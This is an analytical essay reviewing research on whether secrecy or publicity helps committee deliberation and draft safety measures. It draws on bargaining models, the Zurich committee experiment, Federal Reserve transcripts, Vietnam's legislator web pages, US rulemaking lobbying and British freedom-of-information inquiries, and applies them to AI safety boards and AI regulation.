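In a bargaining model, the status quo is whatever happens if the talks fail. Suppose a company's safety and commercial heads are negotiating over the proposed two-week wait between testing and release. In private they might settle on one week. With both departments watching, the safety head insists on two weeks and the commercial head on none. If the company keeps releasing models as before when they disagree, the result of negotiating openly is that no wait is adopted. But if no model can go out until both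 of them sign, the same posturing delays release indefinitely, which is more cautious than anything anyone proposed.

"Polarization and Publicity" (Stasavage, 2007) models representatives who know something their constituents don't about which policy would work. Some also have biases their constituents don't share. A representative acting in public has a reason to choose what constituents would expect from a loyal representative, even when private information favors a different policy. Representatives make more use of what they know when they act in private, but biased ones are also freer to act on biases that publicity would restrain.

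That argument depends on what the audience expects from someone loyal to it, and doesn't need a voting rule that favours the status quo. Publishing a draft AI rule could improve its chances if legislators want to impress voters who are worried about AI. Showing the same draft to investors could make a chief executive who wants to impress them less willing to support it. Disclosing a draft only to affected firms is a bad arrangement on this account because the officials' only outside audience probably wants less caution.

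### Levy on votes for reform

Committees also have a voting rule, and *Decision making in committees* (Levy 2007) shows how that rule can interact with secrecy. In the model, committee members want outsiders to think they are able. Each member knows their own ability, and they vote without first discussing the question. Outsiders see each member's vote if voting is open, but if it is secret they see only the committee's decision and judge every member by it.

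In Levy's main example, the existing policy stays in place unless a supermajority votes for reform, so the rule already favors the status quo. She found that secret voting strengthens this bias, because members who know that outsiders will judge them by the group's decision go along with it and vote against reform more often. When outsiders can see individual votes, this effect disappears and the committee accepts reform more often.

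Open committees may pass more reforms partly because their ablest members want to stand out. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) describes Levy's result as showing that able members who vote in public try to distinguish themselves from less able colleagues by voting too often against the option that looked likelier at the outset. Levy also found that a secret committee with the right voting rule can make better decisions than an open one.

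Whether Levy's result supports publishing safety votes depends on what a company or government treats as the reform. Suppose a company releases each model unless two thirds of a safety board votes to hold it back. Holding back is then the reform, and open voting should make it more likely. If the company instead keeps each model in-house until two thirds of the board votes for release, release is the reform, and open voting should make release more likely. Repealing a pause commitment like the one Anthropic once had would also count as a reform.

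### What happened in a Zurich laboratory

Fehrler and Hughes (2016; journal version 2018) reached the opposite conclusion about the status quo in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. In their model, a two-member committee changes the status quo only if both members vote to change it. Keeping it and changing it are equally likely to be right. Able members know the right answer, less able members have a weak hint, and each member cares only about being thought able. Unlike Levy's members, they can talk before voting.

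Secrecy is valuable when members can talk before they vote. If outsiders see only the decision, they must form the same opinion of both members, so both benefit from getting it right. They tell each other how good their information is, and the less certain one defers. In public, neither wants to admit to having weak information. A member who switches between the discussion and the vote also looks less able, because an able member would never need to switch. Members therefore stick to their first answers even when they think those answers are wrong. If the two disagree, they can't produce a unanimous vote, so the status quo survives.

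Fehrler and Hughes tested this on 132 students in Zurich in May 2013. Each student played 20 rounds in shifting groups of three, with two voters and an observer. The voters had to work out whether a coin toss had selected a blue jar or a red one. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball that always matched the jar. Other voters received a ball that matched 55% of the time. The voters declared a colour in a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. Blue was the status quo, and choosing red required both votes.

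The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Voters earned more when the estimate was higher, and observers earned more when it was accurate. In the secret treatment, observers saw only the committee's decision and the true colour. In the fully open treatment, they also saw the straw poll, the chat and the individual votes. In a third treatment, "mild transparency", they saw the votes but not the discussion.

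| What observers saw of the committee | Wrongly changed the status quo | Wrongly kept the status quo | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The middle columns give the share of committees that erred when blue was right and when red was right. Full openness raised the total error rate by about six percentage points but had a much larger effect on which way the committees erred. When change was right, secret committees chose it 74% of the time and fully open ones 49%. With the two colours weighted equally, secret committees changed the status quo in about 51% of cases and fully open ones in about 33%. Under these conditions, a cautious proposal that needs everyone's consent would do badly in a fully open committee, whether or not it was a good idea.

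Fehrler and Hughes showed, however, that the person a committee serves should prefer openness if they care enough about avoiding a wrong change, because open committees change things less often. Applied to AI, this would favour deliberating openly about whether to weaken a safeguard already in force, if weakening it requires unanimity. Observers in the experiment earned three times as much for a correct blue decision as for a correct red one. They earned more from the committees' decisions under full openness than under secrecy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

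The chats support the proposed explanation. In the secret treatment, 91.5% of voters told their partner whether they were well informed, and fewer than 1% of those statements were lies. In the fully open treatment, only 49.5% made any such statement; four fifths of them said they were well informed, and 51.4% of those claims were false. When a partner claimed to know the answer and named the other colour, poorly informed voters always gave way in the secret treatment, but slightly less than half the time in the fully open one.

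The students were still more honest than the theory predicted. The theory predicted that poorly informed voters in the open treatment would never switch after the straw poll, but 30.8% did. When red was right and only one of two disagreeing voters was well informed, it predicted that every open committee would get it wrong, but only 44.8% did. Some people may dislike lying, or may want the group to succeed even when they gain nothing from it. These motives may be stronger among colleagues than among strangers in a laboratory.

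When votes were published but discussion stayed private, error rates were statistically indistinguishable from those under full openness, although Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that this treatment would work as well as full secrecy. The apparent reason is that well-informed voters withheld what they knew. In the straw poll, 19.2% of them lied about their colour, while none did under full secrecy. When votes are published, a well-informed voter gets credit for voting correctly and loses nothing when a misled partner gets it wrong. A company that published its safety board's votes but kept the discussion confidential might have the same problem if members were competing for a reputation.

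The experiment provides only limited evidence about AI policy. The voters gained nothing directly from the committee's decision, so they had no interest comparable to protecting a product launch or avoiding a disaster. They also learned the true colour at the end of every round. The 132 students belonged to only 14 separate matching groups, so there were few independent observations.

The disagreement with Levy over whether secrecy protects the status quo is also unresolved. Both models are sensible and their rules look similar, but they lead to opposite conclusions. Fehrler and Hughes let members talk before voting and treat both options as equally likely in advance, while in Levy's model members don't talk and one option looks likelier. Discussion alone doesn't explain the difference, because Fehrler and Hughes note that without it their secret committee would still vote strategically to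 overcome the unanimity rule.

### Members with a stake in the answer

Mattozzi and Nakaguma added personal interests, which the Zurich voters lacked. Each member of their committee either knows the right answer or knows nothing, and each gains extra if a favoured option wins. Members also want the committee to be right and want to look competent. They can vote for either option or abstain. A simple majority decides and ties are broken at random, so neither option has the advantage of being the status quo.

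In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's model, public voting improves the votes of competent members but worsens those of incompetent ones. A member who knows the right answer but has a strong interest in the wrong one would be embarrassed to vote for it publicly, and so is less likely to follow that bias. An uninformed member would do best to abstain and leave the decision to better-informed colleagues, but abstaining in public looks like ignorance, so that member votes anyway and often follows their bias. Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that public voting produces better decisions when biases are strong, and secret voting produces better ones when biases are weak.

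Their laboratory study used four treatments, combining a strong or weak bias with a large or small reward for voting correctly. The large reward stood in for public voting and the small one for secret voting. Consistent with the model, a significantly larger share of informed participants voted correctly in the public treatment when biases were strong, and a significantly larger share of uninformed participants abstained in the secret treatment when biases were weak.

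The model doesn't explain some participants' behavior well. A considerable share of informed people voted correctly despite large incentives to follow their bias, and a fair number of uninformed people voted against their bias. Because the experimenters set the rewards themselves, they could show how people respond to a larger reputational stake but not whether publishing votes would create one.

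The distinction is still useful for AI companies. A commercial director who understands a model's dangers but whose bonus depends on its launch is a competent member with a strong bias, and a public record might help. A board member with little technical knowledge and only mild preferences might be more willing to abstain if the vote is secret. Many committees contain both kinds of people, so one disclosure rule will not suit every member.

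Publicity may also make members work harder. In *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012), members can put in effort to learn more before deciding. They put in more effort under transparency, and correct decisions become more likely. A reviewer who expects outsiders to read the comments on a safety memo might read the memo more carefully. The Zurich experiment couldn't measure this benefit because voters received their information without having to work for it.

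### How committees and lobbyists respond to openness

People can also evade a disclosure rule. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, modelled experts who care about the decision and about looking competent. In the model, these experts prefer to hide their disagreements, so if they must publish transcripts, they meet privately before the official meeting. The paper cites supporting evidence from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee.

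The effect of these pre-meetings is uncertain. In the Zurich "mild transparency" treatment, students likewise discussed in private and then voted in public. Fehrler and Hughes predicted from theory that this would restore honest discussion, but the students made almost as many mistakes as in the fully open treatment. Pre-meetings may also leave a poorer record. If a safety board rejects the two-week wait at an unrecorded breakfast and then publishes the record of a short, polite meeting, outsiders will know less than they would from confidential minutes released years later.

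Outside pressure is another reason to hide votes. Mattozzi and Nakaguma cite several models in which public voting makes committees more vulnerable to special interests. A firm that wants to reward a member for opposing a safety measure needs to check how that member voted, and a public record lets it do so. *A Capture Theory of Committees* shows that whoever appoints a committee can sometimes do better by concealing who is on it. If the pool of experts is small, the best policy may be to disclose the committee's size but not its members. Lobbyists then know how many people they would have to influence but not whom to approach.

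### Whether anyone writes the draft

Most of the models above start with a question already under consideration. But someone must first be willing to write a draft safety measure, and simple arithmetic shows how the fear of a leak interacts with a leak's effect on existing drafts.

The following numbers are invented. A proposer gains 10 if the company adopts the measure, loses 6 if the draft gets out early and pays 2 in effort to write it. The loss of 6 could be a damaged career or an unpleasant week in the newspapers. The measure has a 0.4 chance of adoption if the draft stays secret. The proposer's expected net gain is:

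net gain = 10 × (overall chance of adoption) − 6 × (leak risk) − 2

Suppose exposure lowers the chance of adoption from 0.4 to 0.3. With a 10% leak risk, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39. The net gain is 3.9 − 0.6 − 2 = 1.3, so the proposer writes the draft. With a 50% leak risk, the overall chance is 0.35 and the net gain is 3.5 − 3 − 2 = −1.5, so the proposer doesn't write it. If exposure instead rallies support and raises the chance of adoption to 0.9, the proposer writes the draft at either level of risk.

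| Chance of adoption if exposed | Leak risk | Net gain to proposer | Does the proposer write it? | Chance the measure is adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 1.3 | Yes | 39% |
| 0.3 | 50% | −1.5 | No | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.9 | Yes | 45% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1.5 | Yes | 65% |

In the hostile case, raising the leak risk from 10% to 50% cuts the chance of adoption from 39% to zero, almost entirely because the proposer no longer writes the draft. If the draft were still written, its chance of adoption would be 35%.

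In the friendly case, a higher leak risk raises the measure's chance of survival from 45% to 65% but lowers the proposer's expected gain from 1.9 to 1.5, so the proposer would still choose secrecy. A proposer's wish for confidentiality is therefore weak evidence that confidentiality helps the proposal.

Rearranging the formula shows which quantities matter:

net gain = 2 + (leak risk) × [10 × (adoption chance if exposed − 0.4) − 6]

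Exposure helps an existing draft whenever it raises the chance of adoption above 0.4, but it helps the proposer only if it raises that chance by more than 0.6, because the extra expected gain must exceed the loss of 6. Starting from 0.4, that would require a probability above 1, so this proposer can never gain from a leak. A proposer with a smaller personal loss or a larger reward for adoption might well want to leak the draft.

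The leak risk at which the proposer stops writing depends on the same quantities. If exposure lowers the chance of adoption to 0.3, the proposer stops once the risk passes about 29%. Even if exposure doesn't affect adoption, the personal loss alone makes the proposer stop at 33%. If the measure would still have at least a 0.8 chance of adoption after exposure, the proposer will write it however likely a leak is.

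A proposer can also write a milder draft. Suppose a five-day wait would bring a gain of 5 if adopted, with a 0.6 chance of adoption whether or not the draft leaked. Writing it would still subtract 2 from its value to the proposer, but a leak would subtract only 1. In the hostile case, with a 10% leak risk, the five-day draft is worth 0.9 and the two-week draft 1.3, so the proposer writes the stronger one. With a 50% leak risk, the five-day draft is worth 0.5 and the two-week draft −1.5, so the proposer writes the five-day version. Because the two-week draft is never written, nobody in the company can see that the proposal was weakened.

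Besides keeping the text secret, the company could protect the proposer by removing their personal loss, perhaps by circulating drafts without names and promising not to punish anyone for a proposal. In the hostile case with a 50% leak risk, this would raise the net gain from −1.5 to 1.5, so the proposer would write the two-week draft despite the risk.

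## Field studies of opened deliberations and privately shared drafts

Members of real committees, unlike the Zurich students, care about what they decide and have careers to protect. Researchers have studied a few cases in which outsiders became able to see their deliberations, or in which some outsiders had private access to officials and others did not. Some of these studies measure how frankly people speak, others measure how a text changes, and only one tracks proposals that failed.

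### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington, including the chair, and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All 19 speak at its eight yearly meetings, but only 12 vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript and filing a copy.

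Most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee learned of the archive of meeting transcripts in October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The chair, Alan Greenspan, told Congress he feared publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would stop trying out half-formed ideas. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members had had good reason to expect this since late 1993.

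Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they began to expect outsiders to read it. Because the members did not choose the change and few saw it coming, the comparison is unusually good evidence about the chilling effect. It is not evidence about premature disclosure, because outsiders could not read a transcript until five years after the decision.

Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to use this episode, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. Formal votes on the committee are nearly always unanimous or close to it, so they measured voiced dissent, which is disagreement with the chair's proposal during the discussion, however the member later votes. They modelled members as experts who worry about their reputations, then compared the discussions before and after the change. Members voiced less dissent once they expected publication.

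A weakness of that comparison is that other things also changed around 1993. The economy moved into a different phase, and Greenspan may have been growing more dominant. If members had less to disagree about, or less hope of winning, dissent would have fallen even without the transcripts.

### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to avoid this problem. They studied the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, covering the four years before and the four years after. This gave them about 900 observations, each of one member at one meeting.

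They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented views they had spent weeks preparing. In the policy discussion, Greenspan spoke first and the others had to react to his proposal. If publicity makes people work harder, the effect should therefore appear mostly in the economic discussion, and any reluctance to stand out should appear mostly in the policy discussion.

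To measure speech, they counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a program that sorts words that tend to appear together into 40 topics and estimates how much of each member's speech falls under each one.

Their main test relies on experience. A newcomer has more reputation to gain or lose than someone with decades in the Federal Reserve system, so newcomers should react more strongly to publicity. In simplified form, they estimated:

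speech measure = member's usual level + level common to that meeting + a × experience + b × experience × (1 after the change, 0 before)

The term for each meeting accounts for anything that affected all members that day, such as a recession. The coefficient b measures how the link between experience and speech changed when members began to expect publication. For numbers spoken in the economic discussion, b was −0.21 per year of experience. This means that a member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague increased their use of numbers by about four more per meeting than the colleague did, or about half the earlier average.

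| | Economic discussion, all members | Economic discussion, extra change for newcomers | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | not clear | not clear | +30% | not clear |
| Statements | not clear | not clear | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | not clear | not clear | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

The percentages are relative to the average before the change. A "newcomer" has 20 years' less experience than the colleague in the comparison, and "not clear" means the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

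In the economic discussion, newcomers spent more time on data and covered a wider range of subjects than their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as extra preparation. In the policy discussion, newcomers asked fewer questions, covered fewer subjects and gave their views in a few long statements. Their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan's proposal rose by 3.5%. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, had described the motive years earlier, saying that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more mildly.

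The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. Hansen and colleagues estimated the probability of dissent from the topics a member talked about, using older meetings that a researcher had coded by hand, rather than reading each speech for disagreement. When they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent instead, newcomers dissented less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With their own measure, the difference lost significance when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40, although its size barely changed.

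The evidence on preparation also has a weakness. Hansen and colleagues reran the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, and nearly all the effects vanished, as they should have. But newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was about as large around the fake date as around the real one, though too noisy to be statistically significant. The increase in time spent on data did not show up around the fake date, so the case for preparation depends more on that increase.

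To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence. A member counted as influential if the subjects they raised at one meeting appeared in what others said at the next, with extra weight if those others were influential themselves. Newcomers became more influential after the change. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the measure of similarity between speeches. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain was at least as large as the loss, but they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

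This is a reasonable reading, but I would hesitate to apply the balance to safety work. Influence here means getting other people to talk about your subject, and a newcomer can do that by bringing data while keeping quiet about an objection that would annoy the chair. On a committee deciding whether to release a model, that objection may matter more than the data.

The results were stronger among the regional presidents than in the whole group. The presidents serve five-year terms and answer to their own boards, while governors' full terms last 14 years. An AI company's researchers have far less job security than either, so expecting publicity may silence them more.

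The Bank of England has tried to publish its deliberations in a way that encourages preparation but not conformity. Its rate-setters argue freely on one day and read out prepared positions on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay. A company's safety board could copy this, although a similar arrangement did little good in the Zurich experiment.

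### What moved out of the room

A transcript covers only what people say in the meeting. Laurence Meyer, then a governor, recalled that Chairman Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such talks.

Calomiris (2020) argues that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and the voting record fits this. Between 1957 and 2013 the presidents cast 241 dissenting votes and the governors 208. Before 1994 the governors cast more than half of all dissents, but from 1994 to 2013 they cast only four, compared with the presidents' 72. The transcripts may not be the reason for the drop, since Greenspan's growing authority over the governors would have had the same effect.

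About 78% of the presidents' dissents favoured tighter policy, compared with 28% of the governors'. Whatever made the governors stop dissenting, the public record would then have shown objections mostly from people who wanted higher rates, even if private opinion was evenly split. The published dissents of an AI safety board could mislead in the same way if the commercial side settled its objections before the vote and the safety side did not.

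Recent work also leaves open how much the other members' candour matters. Gorodnichenko's column uses the transcripts to show that members disagree less about the data than about how interest rates affect the economy. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. If a chief executive dominates a company's release decisions to the same degree, a chilling effect matters mainly because the chief executive hears less from others.

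All of this evidence is about candour. The Federal Reserve has to set a rate at every meeting, so its deliberations have no equivalent of a safety proposal that is dropped without a decision.

### Vietnam's legislators on a news site

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) ran something closer to a true experiment, because they chose at random whom to expose. In the first half of 2010, they worked with VietnamNet, Vietnam's leading online newspaper, and gave web pages to 144 of 462 National Assembly delegates. During the session that began in May, the newspaper posted these delegates' speeches and questions daily, along with a scorecard counting their questions that criticised the government. It also sent each of them a letter saying many people were following their page.

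All of this material was already public. State television showed highlights of the question sessions, and the Assembly posted transcripts in files of 200 pages or more. The experiment made it easy to see what one particular person had said, as a leaked memo with a name on it does.

On average, the exposure had no detectable effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical they were. An effect appeared only where many people could read the pages. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about eight internet subscriptions per 100 people, the estimates imply that exposed delegates asked roughly one fewer question than the comparison group, and that the critical share of their questions fell by more than 12 percentage points. In a province with average access, they imply almost no change.

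Exposed delegates in well-connected provinces also gave more speeches in debates on draft laws, where speakers rarely embarrass a minister. They seem to have done more safe, visible work and less that was risky, much as the newcomers at the Federal Reserve cited more numbers and asked fewer questions.

The exposed delegates were about ten percentage points less likely to keep their seats in the 2011 election, mostly because officials did not renominate them. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters were responsible. Among the exposed delegates who did run again, those who had asked more questions tended to face harder contests and were less likely to win promotion, though this rests on small numbers.

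The main result needs some caution because, although delegates were randomly chosen to get a web page, provinces with good internet access may differ from others in ways that affect the result. Their leaders, for instance, may have been more ambitious and keener to keep their delegates quiet. A drop of one question is also very large when the average delegate asked only 0.37 in that session, and it depends heavily on two cities. Anderson's *Sunshine works*, a World Bank comment on the experiment, disputed its negative conclusion about transparency.

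In a pilot study in Uganda that Malesky and colleagues cite, by contrast, legislators whose performance appeared on public scorecards became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. Ugandan legislators faced competitive elections, so being seen to work could win them votes. Vietnamese delegates, however, were criticising people close to those who controlled their careers.

Employees of an AI company are in a position more like that of the Vietnamese delegates. If a researcher's memo leaks, the executives it embarrasses can block the researcher's promotion, and members of the public who admire the memo have no power to grant one. The parallel is loose, because a researcher can move to another company and a one-party state can punish people more harshly than an employer can. The experiment also measured only candour. Delegates may have raised their criticisms with officials in private,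 and nobody knows whether any policy changed.

### Lobbying before a rule is proposed

Studies of US rulemaking examine selective disclosure and bear more directly on what happens to actual drafts. A federal agency usually drafts a proposal, publishes it for comment and then writes a final version. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the text of important rules before publication. Outsiders can lobby privately before the proposal appears and again during the OMB review.

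*The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) studied lobbying before a rule is proposed. "Ex parte" contacts are private conversations with officials that stay off the public record. The Department of Transportation requires a summary of such contacts in the public file once a rule has been proposed, but no similar restriction applies earlier.

Yackee studied 19 rules from seven transport agencies, on matters such as hazardous cargo, bridge inspections and school bus safety. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency says what it is considering and asks for comments. Some officials told her that agencies use these notices to test reactions to their ideas. Her team sampled 230 commenters and interviewed 133 of them by telephone.

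Of the 126 who answered the question, 49 said they had also been in touch with officials privately, usually face to face. About half of those thought the contact had a moderate to large effect on the rule.

To check such impressions, coders compared each advance notice with what the agency published next, either a proposal or a withdrawal. They judged whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation, and whether each commenter had wanted that. The agency moved in the desired direction for 91 of the 133 commenters. Of those 91, 68 had wanted less regulation and 23 had wanted more. Commenters who reported influential private contacts were more likely to get their way, even after Yackee allowed for other forms of participation.

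Unlike the other studies here, this one includes proposals that failed. Twelve of the 19 rules became final, and the agencies withdrew the other seven. Yackee found signs that private lobbying contributed to withdrawals, but she calls this evidence only suggestive because there were so few rules. She connects this finding to Bachrach and Baratz's idea of nondecision-making.

The measure of influence relies on the lobbyists' own reports, and someone who wanted a rule withdrawn and saw it withdrawn may give too much credit to their own phone call. The sample also leaves out anyone who lobbied privately without sending a public comment. Yackee thinks there are few such people, because a group that might later sue has good reason to put its views on record.

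All 19 rules had also started with a public notice, so their supporters at least knew that something was coming. Supporters of a draft AI rule have less warning when officials show it to a few companies before announcing anything. It is reasonable to guess that private lobbying would then do more damage, but that can't be tested with these data.

### Lobbying at the White House budget office

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined the White House review on a much larger scale, covering more than 1,500 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. For each rule, they used software to compare the draft the agency sent to OMB with the text it published, ignoring changes in punctuation, formatting and order.

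This improved on earlier work, which had relied on OMB's own record of whether a rule changed. That record counts even a moved comma as a change. Haeder and Yackee also modelled which rules attract lobbying, since groups presumably lobby on the rules they most want to alter.

Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more during review when groups lobbied the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Rules were also more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but they found no such pattern when only public interest groups did. They argue that OMB treats lobbying as a signal of how much trouble a rule will cause the president. When every group makes the same complaint, the signal is clear and OMB can give way with little political risk, but when groups disagree, helping one side angers the other, so OMB has more reason to leave the text alone.

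The study measures how much the content of rules changed, but the software does not show whether a rule became weaker or stricter. The comparison also leaves out rules that died during review, because they have no final text. OMB can end a rule this way by stalling it indefinitely or having an agency withdraw it. The link between lobbying and change is an association, and some of it may reflect rules that OMB would have rewritten anyway.

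The study is also about access to the reviewers, which is not quite the same as having the draft. A company that has read the draft can ask for a particular sentence to be removed, so lobbying might be more effective when a company privately has the draft than it was in this study.

### When only one side has the draft

If the signalling explanation is right, officials who show a draft testing requirement only to three AI companies that all dislike it will hear one clear message, and can easily avoid trouble by changing the text. If they also show it to safety researchers, they will hear conflicting messages and have less reason to change it. On this account, wider disclosure could protect a cautious draft even if the companies object just as loudly, provided that its supporters hear about it in time and take part.

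The Federal Reserve and Vietnamese studies suggest that people may word a draft more cautiously when more people will read it. Sharing the text widely but keeping the names and internal arguments private could reduce this problem, since the harm in those studies came from exposing individuals and what they said.

Officials have good reasons to consult companies. Yackee points out that agencies often lack technical data that regulated firms have, and a rule written without these firms might be impossible to carry out. The gap is even wider in frontier AI, where a few developers hold most of the information about their own models. *Democratizing Rule Development* (2021), a law review article, argues for including absent groups in the early stages of rulemaking too, which would keep the technical advice while making it less one-sided.

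Comparing texts also misses whatever officials leave out of the first draft. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes research on how business lobbying can intimidate agencies, which may not show up as a difference between the proposed and final rules. If an agency expected opposition and softened its rule before proposing it, the software would record no change during review.

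Haeder and Yackee could study lobbying at OMB partly because President Clinton ordered officials in 1993 to log their meetings with outside groups. Executive orders do not require public comment, and private briefings, such as those about the 2026 order on testing frontier models, may leave no comparable log.

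## Surveys and interviews on whether people hold back

Researchers have to ask people about proposals they thought of but never mentioned, because transcripts and drafts don't record them. In Britain, academics and politicians have asked officials whether the Freedom of Information Act makes them less frank. Management scholars have asked company employees what they keep from their bosses. There is much less evidence about AI company staff.

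### What British officials said about candour

The Act took effect in 2005. The exemptions in sections 35 and 36 are subject to a public interest test, so someone writing a frank memo cannot be sure it will stay private.

Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) published the first systematic evaluation of a freedom of information law anywhere, *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government*. They worked at the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London, which interviewed many officials in central and local government. According to *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, an article by the law firm Kingsley Napley, the Unit concluded that the Act had not harmed the quality of advice, but that written records were perhaps sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself.

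Those two findings are compatible. Suppose an official tells a minister in person that the law should require a two-week wait before model releases. The minister has heard frank advice, but if the file records only that they "discussed options", nobody can estimate the idea's cost or send it to another department, and the next minister won't know that anyone suggested it. A draft safety measure has to be written down, so thin records can hurt it even when officials still speak frankly.

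When the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Freedom of Information Act in 2012, former ministers and senior civil servants told it that the Act was chilling policy discussion. One senior witness complained that the Act was supposed to open up the facts behind decisions but had also exposed the confidential debate. Civil Service World's *Gus FoI report missed chance* quotes Lord O'Donnell, who had recently retired as Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, on how people get round the Act: "You basically find a medium which is not covered by FoI." He added that ministers' mobile phone bills go up.

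O'Donnell also said the Act had "hamstrung" government. According to Democratic Audit's *The Government’s Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion towards damage*, he could offer only isolated examples when pressed. One was hypothetical, and the other came from coalition negotiations, which were unusual circumstances for government.

The Justice Committee said it could not conclude "with any certainty" that the Freedom of Information Act had caused a chilling effect. Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims* reports that the committee found little evidence on the question, but allowed that the most senior policymakers might have a problem, "at least of perception". The committee recommended better guidance for civil servants on their existing protections, which included ministers' power to veto a release.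 Its chairman, Sir Alan Beith, said in a statement on the committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2012) that these protections were enough if officials used them properly.

Three years later ministers ordered another review, the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016), led by Lord Burns, a former head of the Treasury. Campaigners feared that he would recommend weakening the Act. The Commission received more than 30,000 responses and heard ten hours of oral evidence. Worthy and Hazell recount in *Disruptive or beneficial?* that, to some surprise, it found the Act was "generally working well" and saw no evidence for radical change.

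None of the three inquiries found proof of serious harm to candour, and they differed mainly in how much weight they gave to senior people's worries. This is partly because they heard from different people. The Constitution Unit spoke to officials across central and local government about their ordinary work, while the strongest complaints to the Justice Committee came from people who had sat in on the most sensitive conversations in the country. Both groups may be right about their own jobs. But rank doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Lord Kerslake, who followed O'Donnell as head of the civil service, rejected the claims of a chilling effect, according to Civil Service World's *Freedom of Information review*.

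The inquiries also had different purposes. The academics were describing how the Act worked, while the committee had to decide whether to recommend cutting back a public right and wanted "more substantial evidence" before doing so. The American judges who developed the deliberative process privilege had accepted much less evidence. The Commission's 30,000 respondents chose to write in, so their number is weak evidence of how common any experience was.

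### Why testimony settles so little

People on both sides of this argument have motives that could bias their answers, even if they aren't lying. A senior official who dislikes answering requests under the Act has a reason to say that it damages advice. An official who says advice is as frank as ever is defending their professionalism, because the alternative is to admit giving ministers less than honest advice.

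Even an honest official may not know whether people hold back more than they used to. Officials who joined after 2005 never worked under the old rules. Those who did have to remember how bluntly they wrote years ago, and they can only guess what their colleagues left out.

Records can become thinner for other reasons, since officials would have moved some business from paper to phones whatever the law said. In *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, Worthy (2025), one of the Constitution Unit researchers, recalls the early fear of government by Post-it note or WhatsApp and warns that private messaging now threatens the Act's benefits. Officials may use WhatsApp to avoid the Act or because it is convenient, and an interviewee may not be able to say which mattered more.

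The studies of the Federal Reserve avoided these problems because researchers had the words spoken before and after the change. A similar study is becoming possible in Britain, where the papers from 2005 are now old enough to have lost the protection of section 35. Historians could compare submissions to ministers from just before and just after the Act took effect to check whether the written advice became blander, though they would still miss whatever officials said aloud.

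### What employees keep from their bosses

People in private companies hold back too. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries for 25 to 45 minutes each. The interviewees came from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university.

Of the 40 respondents, 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not.

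Most interviewees had kept quiet about more than one thing. Fifteen mentioned the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, fourteen mentioned problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it, and nine mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions. The memo proposing a two-week wait would fit the last two groups. One man at a nonprofit said that when a research process had flaws, "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects."

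The reasons they gave were mostly social:

| Reason for staying silent | People out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
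| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 8 |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

People could give several reasons. The order of the list shouldn't carry much weight, because the numbers of people who cited fear of being labeled and fear of being punished differ by only three.

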